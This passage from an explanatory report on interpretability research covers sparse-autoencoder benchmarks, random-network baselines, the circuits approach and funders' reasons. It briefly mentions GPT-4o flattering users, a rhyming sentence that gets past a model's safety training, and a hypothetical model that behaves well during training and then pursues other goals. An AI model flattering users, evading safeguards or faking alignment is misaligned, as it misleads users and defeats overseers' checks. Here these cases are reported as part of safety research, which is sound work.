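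Matryoshka was the best design on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity, but a researcher who looked only at the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction would have rejected it, because it ranked fifth there. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction in every design but also made absorption worse, though only slightly in Matryoshka.

SAEBench mostly compared autoencoders with each other. Other studies compared them with simpler tools, and the autoencoders mostly did no better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) summarizes three of these studies.

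AxBench, by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025), compared ways of steering a model, which means changing its activations to push its output towards a concept, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude. Sparse autoencoders did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. They also did worse than difference in means, which takes the average activations for texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't.

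Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features with plain logistic regression, a standard statistical method that long predates deep learning. They tested both with scarce data, wrong labels, and test examples unlike the training examples. The autoencoder classifiers did worse, even though a ready-made dictionary of meaningful features should help most in these conditions, because it leaves the classifier less to learn from the data. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team reported similar results on a safety-relevant task and said it was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

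These critics had little reason to want the method to fail. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the Kantamneni study and the DeepMind report. Nanda had also co-written the BatchTopK and Matryoshka papers, and Rajamanoharan had led the work on Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders.

MIB added a test of whether features play the role that researchers assign to them. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, and a researcher claims to have found the feature that represents the carry. She runs the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and copies that feature's value into the run on 17 + 25. If she is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

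Mueller and colleagues looked for what in a model represents the position of the right answer among the four choices in grade-school science questions. In Gemma-2-2B, a method that learns its features from examples of the concept scored 76% on average across layers, compared with 63% for selected raw neurons and 54% for selected autoencoder features. They concluded that autoencoder features were no better than neurons across the benchmark as a whole.

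In SAEBench, autoencoders clearly beat raw activations at sparse probing, which seems to contradict this result, but the two benchmarks test different things. Sparse probing allows only a few features and measures whether they contain information about a concept, while MIB lets the researcher select as many neurons as she needs and measures whether changing them changes the model's answer. An autoencoder can therefore concentrate a concept in fewer features without giving better control over it.

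One of several replies from defenders is *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, which *CE-Bench* (2025) cites. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov wrote it and also worked on MIB. If they are right, poor steering results may partly reflect a poor choice of features.

Another defence of sparse autoencoders is that the winning methods work only for concepts chosen in advance. Logistic regression can find sarcasm only after somebody has labelled sarcastic sentences, while a sparse autoencoder might reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for. This matters for AI safety, where the worrying behaviour may be unfamiliar. But methods for finding unexpected things are much harder to score, so judging sparse autoencoders this way means losing the numbers that made the research easy to compare.

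Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, defended interpretability as a whole in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), arguing that it had already improved AI systems. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysis to find a record-setting ImageNet classifier. However, he had no success story for safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step involved analysing the model's circuits. Potts would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually.

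### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some regions in the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check for neural networks. A researcher analyses the trained network, then repeats the same analysis on copies with random weights. If *k* of *B* random copies score at least as well as the trained one, then:

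p = (1 + *k*) ÷ (1 + *B*)

With 100 random copies, of which 4 do at least as well, p is 5/101, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The paper applied this test to BERT, a language model from Google. Simple classifiers using the activations of any layer could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing. But no layer gave significantly better results than the same layer in 100 randomized copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the same layers in the copies.

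BERT may still encode information about film reviews despite these results. As in Zhang and Bowman's 2018 study of parts of speech, a classifier can use information about words that remains after they pass through random layers. The comparison with random copies therefore measures how much training adds to that information.

Training clearly helped in another of the paper's experiments, which predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations on their names. The initial word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained final layers did significantly better than the random ones. So the model had learned something about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

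Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly on such controls. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable features in transformers, the usual kind of language model, that had not been trained. Anton Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but used random features. Chanin reports that the random features matched those of trained autoencoders on automated explanation scores, sparse probing and causal editing. This result is hard to dismiss because the same measures were supposed to show that the trained features were good.

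*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines, are statistical precautions added after a method had failed. This is its answer to the possible objection that these are faults in particular methods, which better methods will fix. It also argues that the precautions take little compute, since twenty random copies are enough to reach p < 0.05 and some controls need no retraining. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. That exemption could cover much of the early work with feature visualization.

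### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

MIB and SAEBench both appeared at ICML in 2025, so papers about how to measure interpretability had become publishable. SAEBench came out of the MATS training programme with a grant from Open Philanthropy, which therefore paid for evidence that the field's most convenient metric was unreliable, much as it had supported Brendel, a critic of feature visualization.

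MIB has two public leaderboards and keeps some of its test data secret so that entrants can't tune their methods to it. BlackboxNLP used MIB for a competition in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants improved circuit scores by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable. On the test with swapped features, more flexible, non-linear methods made substantial gains. Those gains deserve some suspicion, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a sufficiently flexible method can score highly even when the network doesn't work as the researcher proposes.

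SAEBench is still the standard test for sparse autoencoders, but Chanin, who helped create it, found serious faults in it. Two of its measures involve removing features. In one, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a set in which every doctor is male, then remove the features most associated with gender and see whether the bias goes away. In the other, they remove the features for one profession and check whether this harms the classifier for that profession but not the classifiers for other professions.

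Chanin tracked these two scores while autoencoders were training. When he removed 500 features at a time, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. He also created artificial data from 16,384 known features, which let him build a perfect autoencoder. On the gender-style test, it scored below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. He advises against using either measure. Matryoshka had come first on five measures, including these two, so the evidence for that design is weaker than it seemed in 2025, though its advantages on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing remain.

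The best measure was an expanded version of sparse probing, based on the Kantamneni study, that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It could distinguish very different designs, but not reliably variants of the same design, which researchers usually need to compare. Chanin trained four versions of Matryoshka three times each, changing only the random starting point. On several measures, each of the three rounds produced a different winner. A team that ran the benchmark only once could have published a version that came first by chance.

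He used only one language model for these comparisons, and artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter. Still, the error in an autoencoder's copy of its input separated the autoencoders more clearly than any other measure, and with the least noise. Someone with a slightly better design can therefore demonstrate the improvement most convincingly with this error, which SAEBench had already shown to be a poor guide to the other measures.

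## What did treating neural networks as a natural science change, and whom did it attract?

Five years before MIB and SAEBench appeared, Olah's group proposed a way to judge interpretability research without a score. *Zoom In* describes two standards researchers were already considering. People from deep learning wanted benchmarks, and people from human-computer interaction wanted user studies, like the experiments Borowski's team ran. Both mainly measure whether a method is useful. Olah's group also wanted to know whether the method's findings were true, and turned to natural science for a way to judge that.

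On this view, a trained network is something to observe and experiment on, as a biologist studies an organism. Researchers should make falsifiable claims about a particular network, such as "This neuron in InceptionV1 detects curves." Such a claim can be a finding even if it doesn't raise a benchmark score or help any user.

Few people were working this way in 2020. A whole network is so complicated that it is hard to say anything both interesting and reliably true about it, so *Zoom In* recommends studying very small parts. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when she edits its weights. But a true statement about a circuit covers very little of what the model does. Olah and his co-authors hoped that researchers could eventually break down claims about a model's overall behaviour into claims about circuits, but they had not yet done it.

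They also discussed status openly. They thought interpretability researchers worried about not being taken seriously because their work seemed too qualitative to be scientific. In response, they pointed to the history of the microscope. Scientists made little use of it for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings that included the first picture of a cell, and the discovery of cells was also qualitative. The example is encouraging, but they chose a success, and plenty of careful observation has led nowhere.

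The article's other historical comparison is more cautious. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells, and the third, that they form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. In the same spirit, Olah and his co-authors made three claims about neural networks: features are their basic units, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models.

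### What would count against a curve detector

*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. For each one, it is easy to say what result would have counted against the claim.

| Test | What the team found | What would have counted against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | They reliably contain curves | Images of something else |
| Photographs | The strongest responses are to curves in the expected orientation | Strong responses to photographs without curves |
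| Artificial images | Weak responses to straight lines and sharp corners | Equally strong responses to lines or corners |
| Rotated photographs | The response fades and the neuron for the next orientation takes over | A response that stays the same at every angle |
| Incoming weights | Connections from earlier curve detectors form the shape of a curve | Strong connections from unrelated features |
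| Later use | The neuron feeds detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces | Use mainly by features that have nothing to do with curves |
| Hand-built copy | Weights set by hand behave much like the originals | A copy that behaves differently |

Several of these tests come from research on animal vision, and neuroscientists helped improve the work. In 2019, the vision scientist Brian Wandell pressed the team on tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as a stimulus gradually changes, and on studying neurons in families.

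The last three tests examine the connections as well as the responses. A neuron in this network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that earlier curve detectors at five points along an arc each have an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5. The total is 5 × 2 × 0.5 = 5. If the curve bends the opposite way, a different set of earlier detectors responds. Their weights are −0.5, so the total is −5 and the neuron outputs zero. If this account is right, exchanging the two sets of weights should make the neuron respond to the opposite curve instead of the original one.

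A mistaken interpretation of a neuron is less likely to pass seven tests than one. The visualization of Geirhos's altered unit showed a doughnut, but the unit responded to photographs of feathers, so it would have failed the second test as a doughnut detector. The evidence still doesn't rule out rare stimuli that activate a curve neuron for other reasons. The team also did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

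The standard works less well for the article's general claims. The neuron that responds to both cats and cars looks like a counterexample to the idea that networks consist of meaningful features. *Zoom In* explains such neurons by superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several neurons to fit in more features than it has neurons. Some direct evidence supports this explanation, since one layer has a neuron for cars and the next layer distributes the car signal among neurons that mostly detect dogs.

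But once superposition is allowed, no single confusing neuron can refute the general claim, because the true feature might be a combination of neurons that nobody has found. Sparse autoencoders are used to look for those combinations, and the good scores of random features show how easily such a search can appear to succeed.

### Organisms and programs

Olah developed the comparison with biology in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He called it a rough note, described himself as a lay person in biology and told readers to take the analogies with "a big grain of salt".

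Training resembles evolution because both repeatedly favour changes that improve performance, and both produce complicated structures that nobody designed. Olah suggested that features might compete inside a network. If two circuits compute nearly the same thing and one does it better, training strengthens the other less and less, and its neurons may end up computing something else. He thought he had seen something like this early in training, but he had low confidence in the observation.

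The analogy fails in at least two ways. Evolution works through random mutations across a population, while gradient descent calculates how to adjust every weight in a single network. Symmetrical bodies also evolved on their own, whereas people designed vision networks to use the same weights at every position in an image. Olah thought transformers, which can learn more of their structure, were closer to the biological case.

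Circuits research resembles anatomy because researchers find small parts, connected in regular ways, before they have a theory of the whole. Distinctive patterns of weights might correspond to tissues, and groups of neurons that share a task might correspond to brain regions. Systems biologists already look for motifs, patterns of connection that recur in networks of genes, and motifs help with neural networks too. For example, curve detectors for different orientations have roughly the same weights, rotated, so a researcher who understands one largely understands the rest. Olah estimated that using this repetition could simplify some early vision circuits by as much as fifty times. But many methods for finding motifs assume that most possible connections are absent, and in a neural network most of them are present.

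The third analogy compares features that recur across models to convergent evolution, and it matters most for the practical value of the research. Dolphins and bats evolved echolocation independently, and similarly, *Zoom In* reports curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. A discovery about one model will help with the next if important features are universal, but otherwise it may lose most of its value when a company replaces the model.

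The article calls its evidence for universality "anecdotal". Two features in different networks, such as a fur detector and a dog detector, can respond to mostly the same images without being the same feature. Networks trained on the same photographs could also develop the same features because of the photographs, though the team found some of these features in a network trained on pictures of places. Olah also noted that the analogy is imperfect because echolocation is an ability, while a recurring circuit is an internal part. A closer comparison might be the same mutation arising independently several times.

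A better test would be to predict a feature of brains from an artificial network. *Zoom In* describes neurons that could provide such a test. They respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected these neurons, and some neuroscientists they spoke to thought that brains might have them too. Olah had doubted that artificial networks had more than a superficial connection to neuroscience, but he changed his mind after his team kept finding things that neuroscientists had found first, such as the CLIP neurons that respond to both pictures and names.

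Olah also compares a trained network to a compiled computer program in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In this comparison, the parameters are the program, the network's architecture is the machine that runs it, and interpretability is reverse engineering. An engineer can hope to recover something tidy from a compiled program, because it usually began as tidy code that a person wrote. Comparing a network to an organism gives less reason for that hope, because an organism never had such a plan.

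The biological comparison continued in work on language models. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) argued that starting from small parts protects researchers from finding whatever they expect. For example, someone looking for a dog detector in a vision network can train a classifier on the layer before the detector, where the network represents only snouts, eyes and fur. The classifier predicts dogs very well by combining these parts itself, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the layer contains a dog detector. Olah hoped to work up from well-understood circuits to larger structures, comparable to organs, but superposition had made such structures much harder to find in language models.

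In the same essay, Olah wrote that the goal was safety, but that the beauty inside neural networks would justify the research even if safety were less pressing. He also thought that such a young field would learn more from researchers who followed their own taste than from those who worked backwards from safety goals. This is a familiar defence of basic science, and it may be correct. But a safety funder might have mixed feelings about it, because work can be scientifically appealing without being valuable for safety.

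Anthropic made the comparison to biology in the title of a 2025 paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which used attribution graphs to study Claude. According to *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay by an advocate of a different approach, the paper calls its methods a "microscope". Anthropic's July 2026 work on a "global workspace" in language models borrowed from cognitive science. The name comes from the theory that many specialized processes in the brain share information by broadcasting it through a common system.

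Borrowed terms can suggest more than an experiment has established. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened with "introspection". Early studies checked only whether language models' reports about themselves were accurate. Philosophers objected that a model might infer the answers from general knowledge about systems like itself, without access to its own states. A later experiment therefore tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey then ran tests that altered models' internal states. Two other researchers concluded that his results showed models noticing that something had changed, but not directly detecting what.

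### The Donkey Kong transistor

If interpretability copies neuroscience, it matters whether its methods work. Those methods are hard to check on brains, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) checked them on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The 6502 ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the 6502's 3,510 transistors and the connections between them, and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

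Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, by fixing it in the "on" state, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, and 186 were necessary for exactly one. Those 186 carried out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one of the games needed while starting up. A researcher who concluded that some of them were *Donkey Kong* transistors would be wrong.

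Tuning curves were misleading too. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. They also summarized the activity of all the transistors as a combination of six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but these matches, though real, explained little about how the chip computes. None of the methods produced anything like an engineering student's description of how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, adds the contents of two registers and stores the result.

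This is uncomfortable for interpretability researchers, who use methods closely related to all of these. They remove attention heads to see what a model can no longer do, measure what activates a neuron, and use sparse autoencoders to describe activations with fewer active parts.

The usual reply is that artificial networks are much easier to study than brains. Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists the advantages. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and repeat the recording on the same neurons. They also know every weight, while neuroscientists struggle even to map which neurons connect.

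But Jonas and Kording had nearly all of this. They could record every transistor, had the complete wiring diagram and could disable any part without affecting its neighbours. They argued that the methods failed even with perfect data, so perfect data can't be enough on its own.

A better reply starts with the suggestions in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" One was to isolate a single computation, because the effects of damage would have been easier to interpret if the chip had been repeating one mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can often do this, as Wang's team did with sentences that differed mainly in which name appeared twice. Another was to have a better theory, because someone who knows that chips contain adders can look for one. Nanda's team had such a theory for modular addition, but there is no such theory for most of what language models do.

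Jonas and Kording also discuss a demanding test of understanding, whether one could replace part of the system with an artificial substitute. The hand-built curve detector comes close to passing this test, so it is stronger evidence than a tuning curve. It also takes much more work to produce, and it covers only one family of neurons in an old vision network.

### Laws, parts and concepts

Some physicists think the biological approach looks at the wrong scale. A litre of gas contains far too many molecules to track, yet a few quantities such as pressure and temperature predict much of its behavior. *Interpretability through two lenses* argues for finding quantities like these in language models. It objects that the current approach adds complexity, since researchers attach extra networks to a model, obtain millions of features and then have to interpret all of them.

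There is some evidence for simple patterns at a large scale. The essay cites a study in which many networks with different designs and training moved through the same small set of possibilities as they learned. Other research found that a simple linear transformation could line up the internal representations of different models. The author dreams of a second law of thermodynamics for language models. It would rule out some things for certain, as the original rules out perpetual motion without specifying how to build a particular engine.

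One reader replied that a quantity averaged over a whole model would be of little use for safety. If a single rhyming sentence can make a model ignore its safety training, that failure is too specific to show up in the average. This seems right for detecting particular failures, but a general law might still help people predict which abilities a larger model will have. The essay's author accepts that the approach may not produce anything directly usable.

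The two approaches may also depend on each other. Olah observed that the ideal gas law works until the gas turns into a liquid, and that predicting such exceptions requires a theory of the small parts. His example from language models was induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns. When they form during training, they cause a visible bump in the otherwise smooth curve of the model's error.

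Philosophers have questioned whether a neural network has one true set of components. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often write as if it did. When a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several, researchers tend to worry about which version is real. Biologists rarely worry about this, because they can study the same animal as molecules, cells or organs. Williams and colleagues recommend choosing whichever description best supports explanation, prediction and control for the purpose at hand.

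If they are right, a claim like "This is the network's real feature for mammals" may be neither true nor false, but researchers can still try to falsify a prediction like "Changing this feature will make the model treat a pig as a reptile." A researcher could, however, excuse any disappointing result by saying that a different description suits a different purpose. She can avoid this by stating the purpose and the prediction before she runs the experiment.

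They also suggest no longer using "feature" to mean both an internal pattern of activity and the thing that pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Whether a model represents its user's age is a separate question from which neurons represent it.

Philosophical criticism has changed some experiments. In 2023 two teams trained classifiers that could predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and one described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the classifiers generalized poorly to new kinds of statement. They also argued that a state isn't a belief unless the model uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the first problem and altered the models' internal states to address the second.

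Experimental researchers paid attention to this conceptual work within about a year. Unlike MIRI's papers, it led directly to experiments they already knew how to run. But these are only a few cases, chosen by people who want philosophy to have a larger role. Williams and colleagues themselves say that few interpretability researchers engage with philosophy.

### Who came

Olah hoped the scientific approach would attract scientists. According to Hubinger's account in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah thought that neuroscientists who trace connections in animal brains, and systems biologists who study how proteins interact, already had much of the expertise they needed. They knew what counts as good evidence about a circuit and had an instinct for recurring patterns. In return, they could get funding, run experiments much more easily and find plenty of new, publishable results.

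Olah's 2019 offer to neuroscientists explicitly included both publishable results and money. If he could already promise funding to neuroscientists who had not yet joined the field, the funders he had in mind were not waiting for neuroscientists to approve of it.

Amodei made a similar offer in a 2025 essay. He wrote that interpretability has "the flavor of basic science" and that much of it doesn't need huge amounts of computing power. He appealed to neuroscientists in particular, arguing that data from artificial networks is much easier to collect and that some of the conclusions might apply to brains. The essay also advertised jobs at Anthropic.

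Documenting these invitations is easier than showing that anyone accepted them because of the scientific framing. The best evidence from the early years is that scientists gave advice. *Zoom In* thanks more than a dozen people for help from neuroscience or systems biology, and Olah had presented its ideas at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. These scientists took the work seriously enough to criticize it, which is a form of esteem that doesn't appear in publication lists. But advising a project is a much smaller commitment than changing fields.

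A researcher's scientific background is weak evidence that treating neural networks as a natural science attracted them. Amodei's doctoral co-advisor was William Bialek, a physicist known for his work on living systems, but Amodei was the one promoting interpretability to other scientists. Tegmark was a cosmologist before he worked on AI, and his interest in AI risk would be enough to explain the move. The clearest statement about what attracts scientists comes from a theoretical physicist who commented on *Interpretability through two lenses* and thought more and more physicists were becoming interested because their methods would obviously be useful. This is one person's impression, and it attributes the interest to the usefulness of physics, not to the comparison with cell biology in *Zoom In*.

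Universities are now involved in interpretability research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which appeared in a machine learning journal, has contributors from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Imperial College London, King's College London and the University of Melbourne. However, some of them were in the field before the Circuits thread began. David Bau of Northeastern, for example, had led *Network Dissection* three years earlier. For others, the growing number of grants and jobs would explain their interest as well as the appeal of treating neural networks as a natural science.

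In 2025, Amodei complained of "substantial cultural resistance in academia" to interpretability, a reaction he found bizarre. The resistance he described came from machine learning, the field whose approval matters most often for careers in interpretability. Neuroscientists could respect the work but have no influence over which papers ICML accepted.

Wider recognition came in January 2026, when MIT Technology Review (2026) included mechanistic interpretability in its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies, which it presents as the innovations likely to have the greatest impact. Journalists choose the list, not neuroscientists or conference reviewers, so it is better evidence of public visibility than of scientific standing. The listing came too late to influence the charities funding this research in 2021 and 2022, but a donor new to the subject today may well have seen it.

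## What reasons did funders give for supporting interpretability?

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 towards the Distill Prize, an award for clear explanations of machine learning. At first sight, the grant looks like paying for prestige, because the prize shared its name with the journal Olah had helped launch and honoured people for presenting ideas well. Distill expected each prize to be worth $10,000. Olah, DeepMind, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google also contributed to the $125,000 endowment.

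Open Philanthropy gave other reasons. It hoped the prize would encourage a culture of understanding machine learning systems deeply, which might make undesirable side effects less likely. Administering the prize would also help its staff meet researchers who thought and wrote clearly, and who might be more open to thinking about risks from advanced AI. Clear explanations could also improve interpretability over time, but Open Philanthropy wrote that this "was not a major consideration in our decision".

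Open Philanthropy also estimated that, without its money, the prize had a 60% chance of running equally well, a 30% chance of running less well and a 10% chance of not going ahead. Since the prize would probably have existed anyway, much of the grant's value to Open Philanthropy must have been in the people it hoped to meet. It also remarked that institutions often failed to support this kind of work. In this case, a lack of academic credit was a reason to fund the work, which is nearly the opposite of funding it for prestige.

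Charities and public agencies have mostly given four kinds of reasons for funding interpretability: the research could make AI safer, it is making visible progress, other scientists respect it, and it will bring capable people into the field. The Distill Prize was mainly an attempt to find such people.

### Problems that nobody thought to test for

In 2021, Open Philanthropy requested proposals on aligning AI systems built from large neural networks. It offered academics, company employees and independent researchers up to $1 million over two years for projects on interpretability, measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, or making AI systems truthful and honest.

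Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal ran Open Philanthropy's call for proposals and warned that their account of the background might not represent the whole organization's views. Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote the section on interpretability. So the case for funding the field came from its best-known researcher, though Open Philanthropy agreed with it enough to publish it and offer money.

Olah (2021) divided safety problems into known and unknown ones. A company can test for a problem it anticipates and use human feedback to train the model out of it. He saw no comparable way to deal with problems nobody had thought to test for. A model might also behave well in training and badly elsewhere. In the extreme case, it would understand that it was in training, behave well until training ended, and then pursue other goals.

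Ordinary software has unanticipated problems too, and engineers look for them by reading the code as well as testing it. Olah argued that if researchers could translate a network's parameters into an algorithm people understand, auditors could look for dangerous behaviour without first having to provoke it.

He also gave an example of an unexpected finding. An analysis of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, had found neurons related to mental health, disability, pregnancy and parental status. One neuron related to Asian culture made the model more likely to choose the phrase "I feel pressured". Research on bias usually focuses on a few categories such as race and gender, so few people would have tested for all of these. The example shows that researchers can find a problem by looking inside a model before they know what to test for, although this problem isn't a catastrophic risk.

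Olah used a visible result, the CLIP neurons, to support a safety argument. The reasons are hard to separate because a funder impressed by the neurons may be responding to their novelty, their relevance to auditing, or both.

Olah came closest to an argument about visible success when he proposed that somebody completely reverse engineer one non-trivial neural network, since nobody fully understood any. He thought that reaching this milestone "might make society much more willing to invest" in interpretability research. Researchers had made the most progress on InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, where they had reverse engineered about 30% of the neurons. The largest circuit they had worked out contained about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, had 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many.

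This sentence supports part of the prestige explanation, since Olah expected an impressive demonstration to attract money. But he was predicting how other people would react to a success that hadn't happened yet. In 2021, when Open Philanthropy was already offering funding, he evidently thought society was still fairly unwilling to invest.

*Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a reply to the call, is by a reader who cared about alignment but had almost no experience of interpretability research. The author had become much more optimistic about the field over the previous four years and gave Olah a lot of credit for that. The author was most impressed by the Olah team's attempt to replace InceptionV1's curve detectors with handwritten versions. Switching off the original neurons lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and the handwritten versions recovered half of the loss.

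The author also cautioned that the sample was small enough for the improvement to be partly noise, and that curves may be one of the easiest things to understand. The author suggested that a newcomer could "finish the job" on curve detectors, but worried that such work would be "quite hard and not adequately appreciated". The author didn't represent a funder, but the comments show that someone can find published results convincing and still expect others to undervalue them.

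### Twenty-four names

Open Philanthropy announced the awards in April 2022. An early version of its announcement, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, gives a total of $14,459,002. A later version with the same title, from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, gives $16,604,737, a figure the foundation updated in May 2025.

The later version lists six people under interpretability, all at universities: David Bau (Northeastern), Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia), Ruth Fong (Princeton), Surya Ganguli (Stanford), Roger Grosse (Toronto) and Yonatan Belinkov (Technion). This seems to fit the prestige explanation, because a funder that wanted respectable research would choose professors, and Bau and Belinkov had been well known in the field for years.

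However, 17 of the 18 people listed under the other research directions were also at universities or degree-granting institutes. The exception was Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organization. An academic post may have made Open Philanthropy more willing to fund someone, but that would also apply to research on human feedback and honest AI, so it can't explain why interpretability in particular received money. Interpretability has a quarter of the names, but the lists give no amounts for individual recipients, so its share of the money could be quite different.

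The early version is also less uniformly academic. Both versions list 24 names, but four in the early one have no institution beside them, including two of the six in interpretability, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang. The later version omits those four and adds four others, all at universities. Both lists begin with "Recipients include", so they may be incomplete, and the grants to individuals may now be listed elsewhere. But the later version on its own makes the awards look more academic than they were.

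Academic standing might still help explain why this round favoured machine learning over agent foundations. Open Philanthropy asked for projects that worked with deep learning systems, which left little room for research on idealized reasoners. It did invite new "definitions and concepts" for research on truthfulness, but it wanted ones that would be fruitful for machine learning research. Such proposals would have been easier for machine learning professors to write and for their peers to assess.

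Open Philanthropy also gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent research on interpretability. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy said little more than that his work aimed to improve human understanding of neural networks. Nanda had no university or other institution behind him, so the grant is evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy paid for academic respectability. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that reputation mattered, because Nanda had already worked on interpretability at Anthropic and people in AI safety knew him.

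Bau, by contrast, received a further $562,128 over two years for research on interpreting language models. In 2021 Open Philanthropy had said that it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer grants, and it required a progress report every six months. A researcher's results could therefore influence their later funding even if conference reviewers never saw them.

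### What Open Philanthropy wanted in 2025

By 2025, Open Philanthropy thought less highly of what interpretability had achieved. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for 21 areas of technical safety research, seven of which concerned the transparency of models. It marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites, including only one of the seven on transparency, which covered practical applications of techniques that use a model's internals.

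Open Philanthropy's reasons for the whole call for proposals were about safety. It worried that AI systems with roughly human abilities might develop goals that conflicted with their developers' goals, and that many methods for controlling such systems would fail once AI became far more capable. Looking inside models could help with both problems. But Open Philanthropy also wrote that "few instances have been found where interpretability methods outperform black-box methods". Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs.

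It therefore required applicants in its favourite transparency area to compare their methods with the best black-box alternatives. For example, a researcher who found a feature that makes a model more truthful when strengthened would have to show that strengthening the feature works better than asking the model to tell the truth or training the model on truthful examples. A picture of the feature wouldn't be enough, nor would a better score on a benchmark that compares features only with other features.

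Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) listed "Avoid hill-climbing metrics" among its criteria for research on finding features. Open Philanthropy would consider thoughtful changes to sparse autoencoders, but it preferred methods that differed more substantially from existing ones. If it had mainly wanted publishable results, small changes would have been a safe choice, since researchers already knew how to score them.

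Open Philanthropy still wanted measurable progress. It complained that interpretability researchers disagreed about how to measure progress and what counted as evidence, and it offered money for new benchmarks to give them clear targets. This conflicts a little with its wish to avoid small changes, because some researchers will make such changes to improve their scores on a successful benchmark.

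It also gave Nanda's study of modular addition as a concrete example of success, and noted how much later research had followed from it. It used this example to argue for funding work to reverse engineer more small networks, but warned that researchers might fit their methods too closely to this example.

Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for applicants in three areas: conceptual research on AI risk, entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and new kinds of language model designed to be more transparent. It warned that, for all three, "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". It also thought that conceptual research and transparent designs had attracted more intellectual interest than their tractability justified.

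Open Philanthropy openly favoured work that it could assess. This is unusually direct evidence that legibility affected its funding decisions. But the same rule counted against transparent designs, which are part of interpretability. The warning was also about whether Open Philanthropy's own staff could judge a proposal, not whether conferences or famous scientists would admire the work.

Open Philanthropy also admitted that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Evaluators can more easily become familiar with a large field than a small one, and Open Philanthropy had helped interpretability grow into a large one. Past grants could therefore improve later applicants' chances simply because evaluators had read more interpretability work.

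### Beyond the first funder

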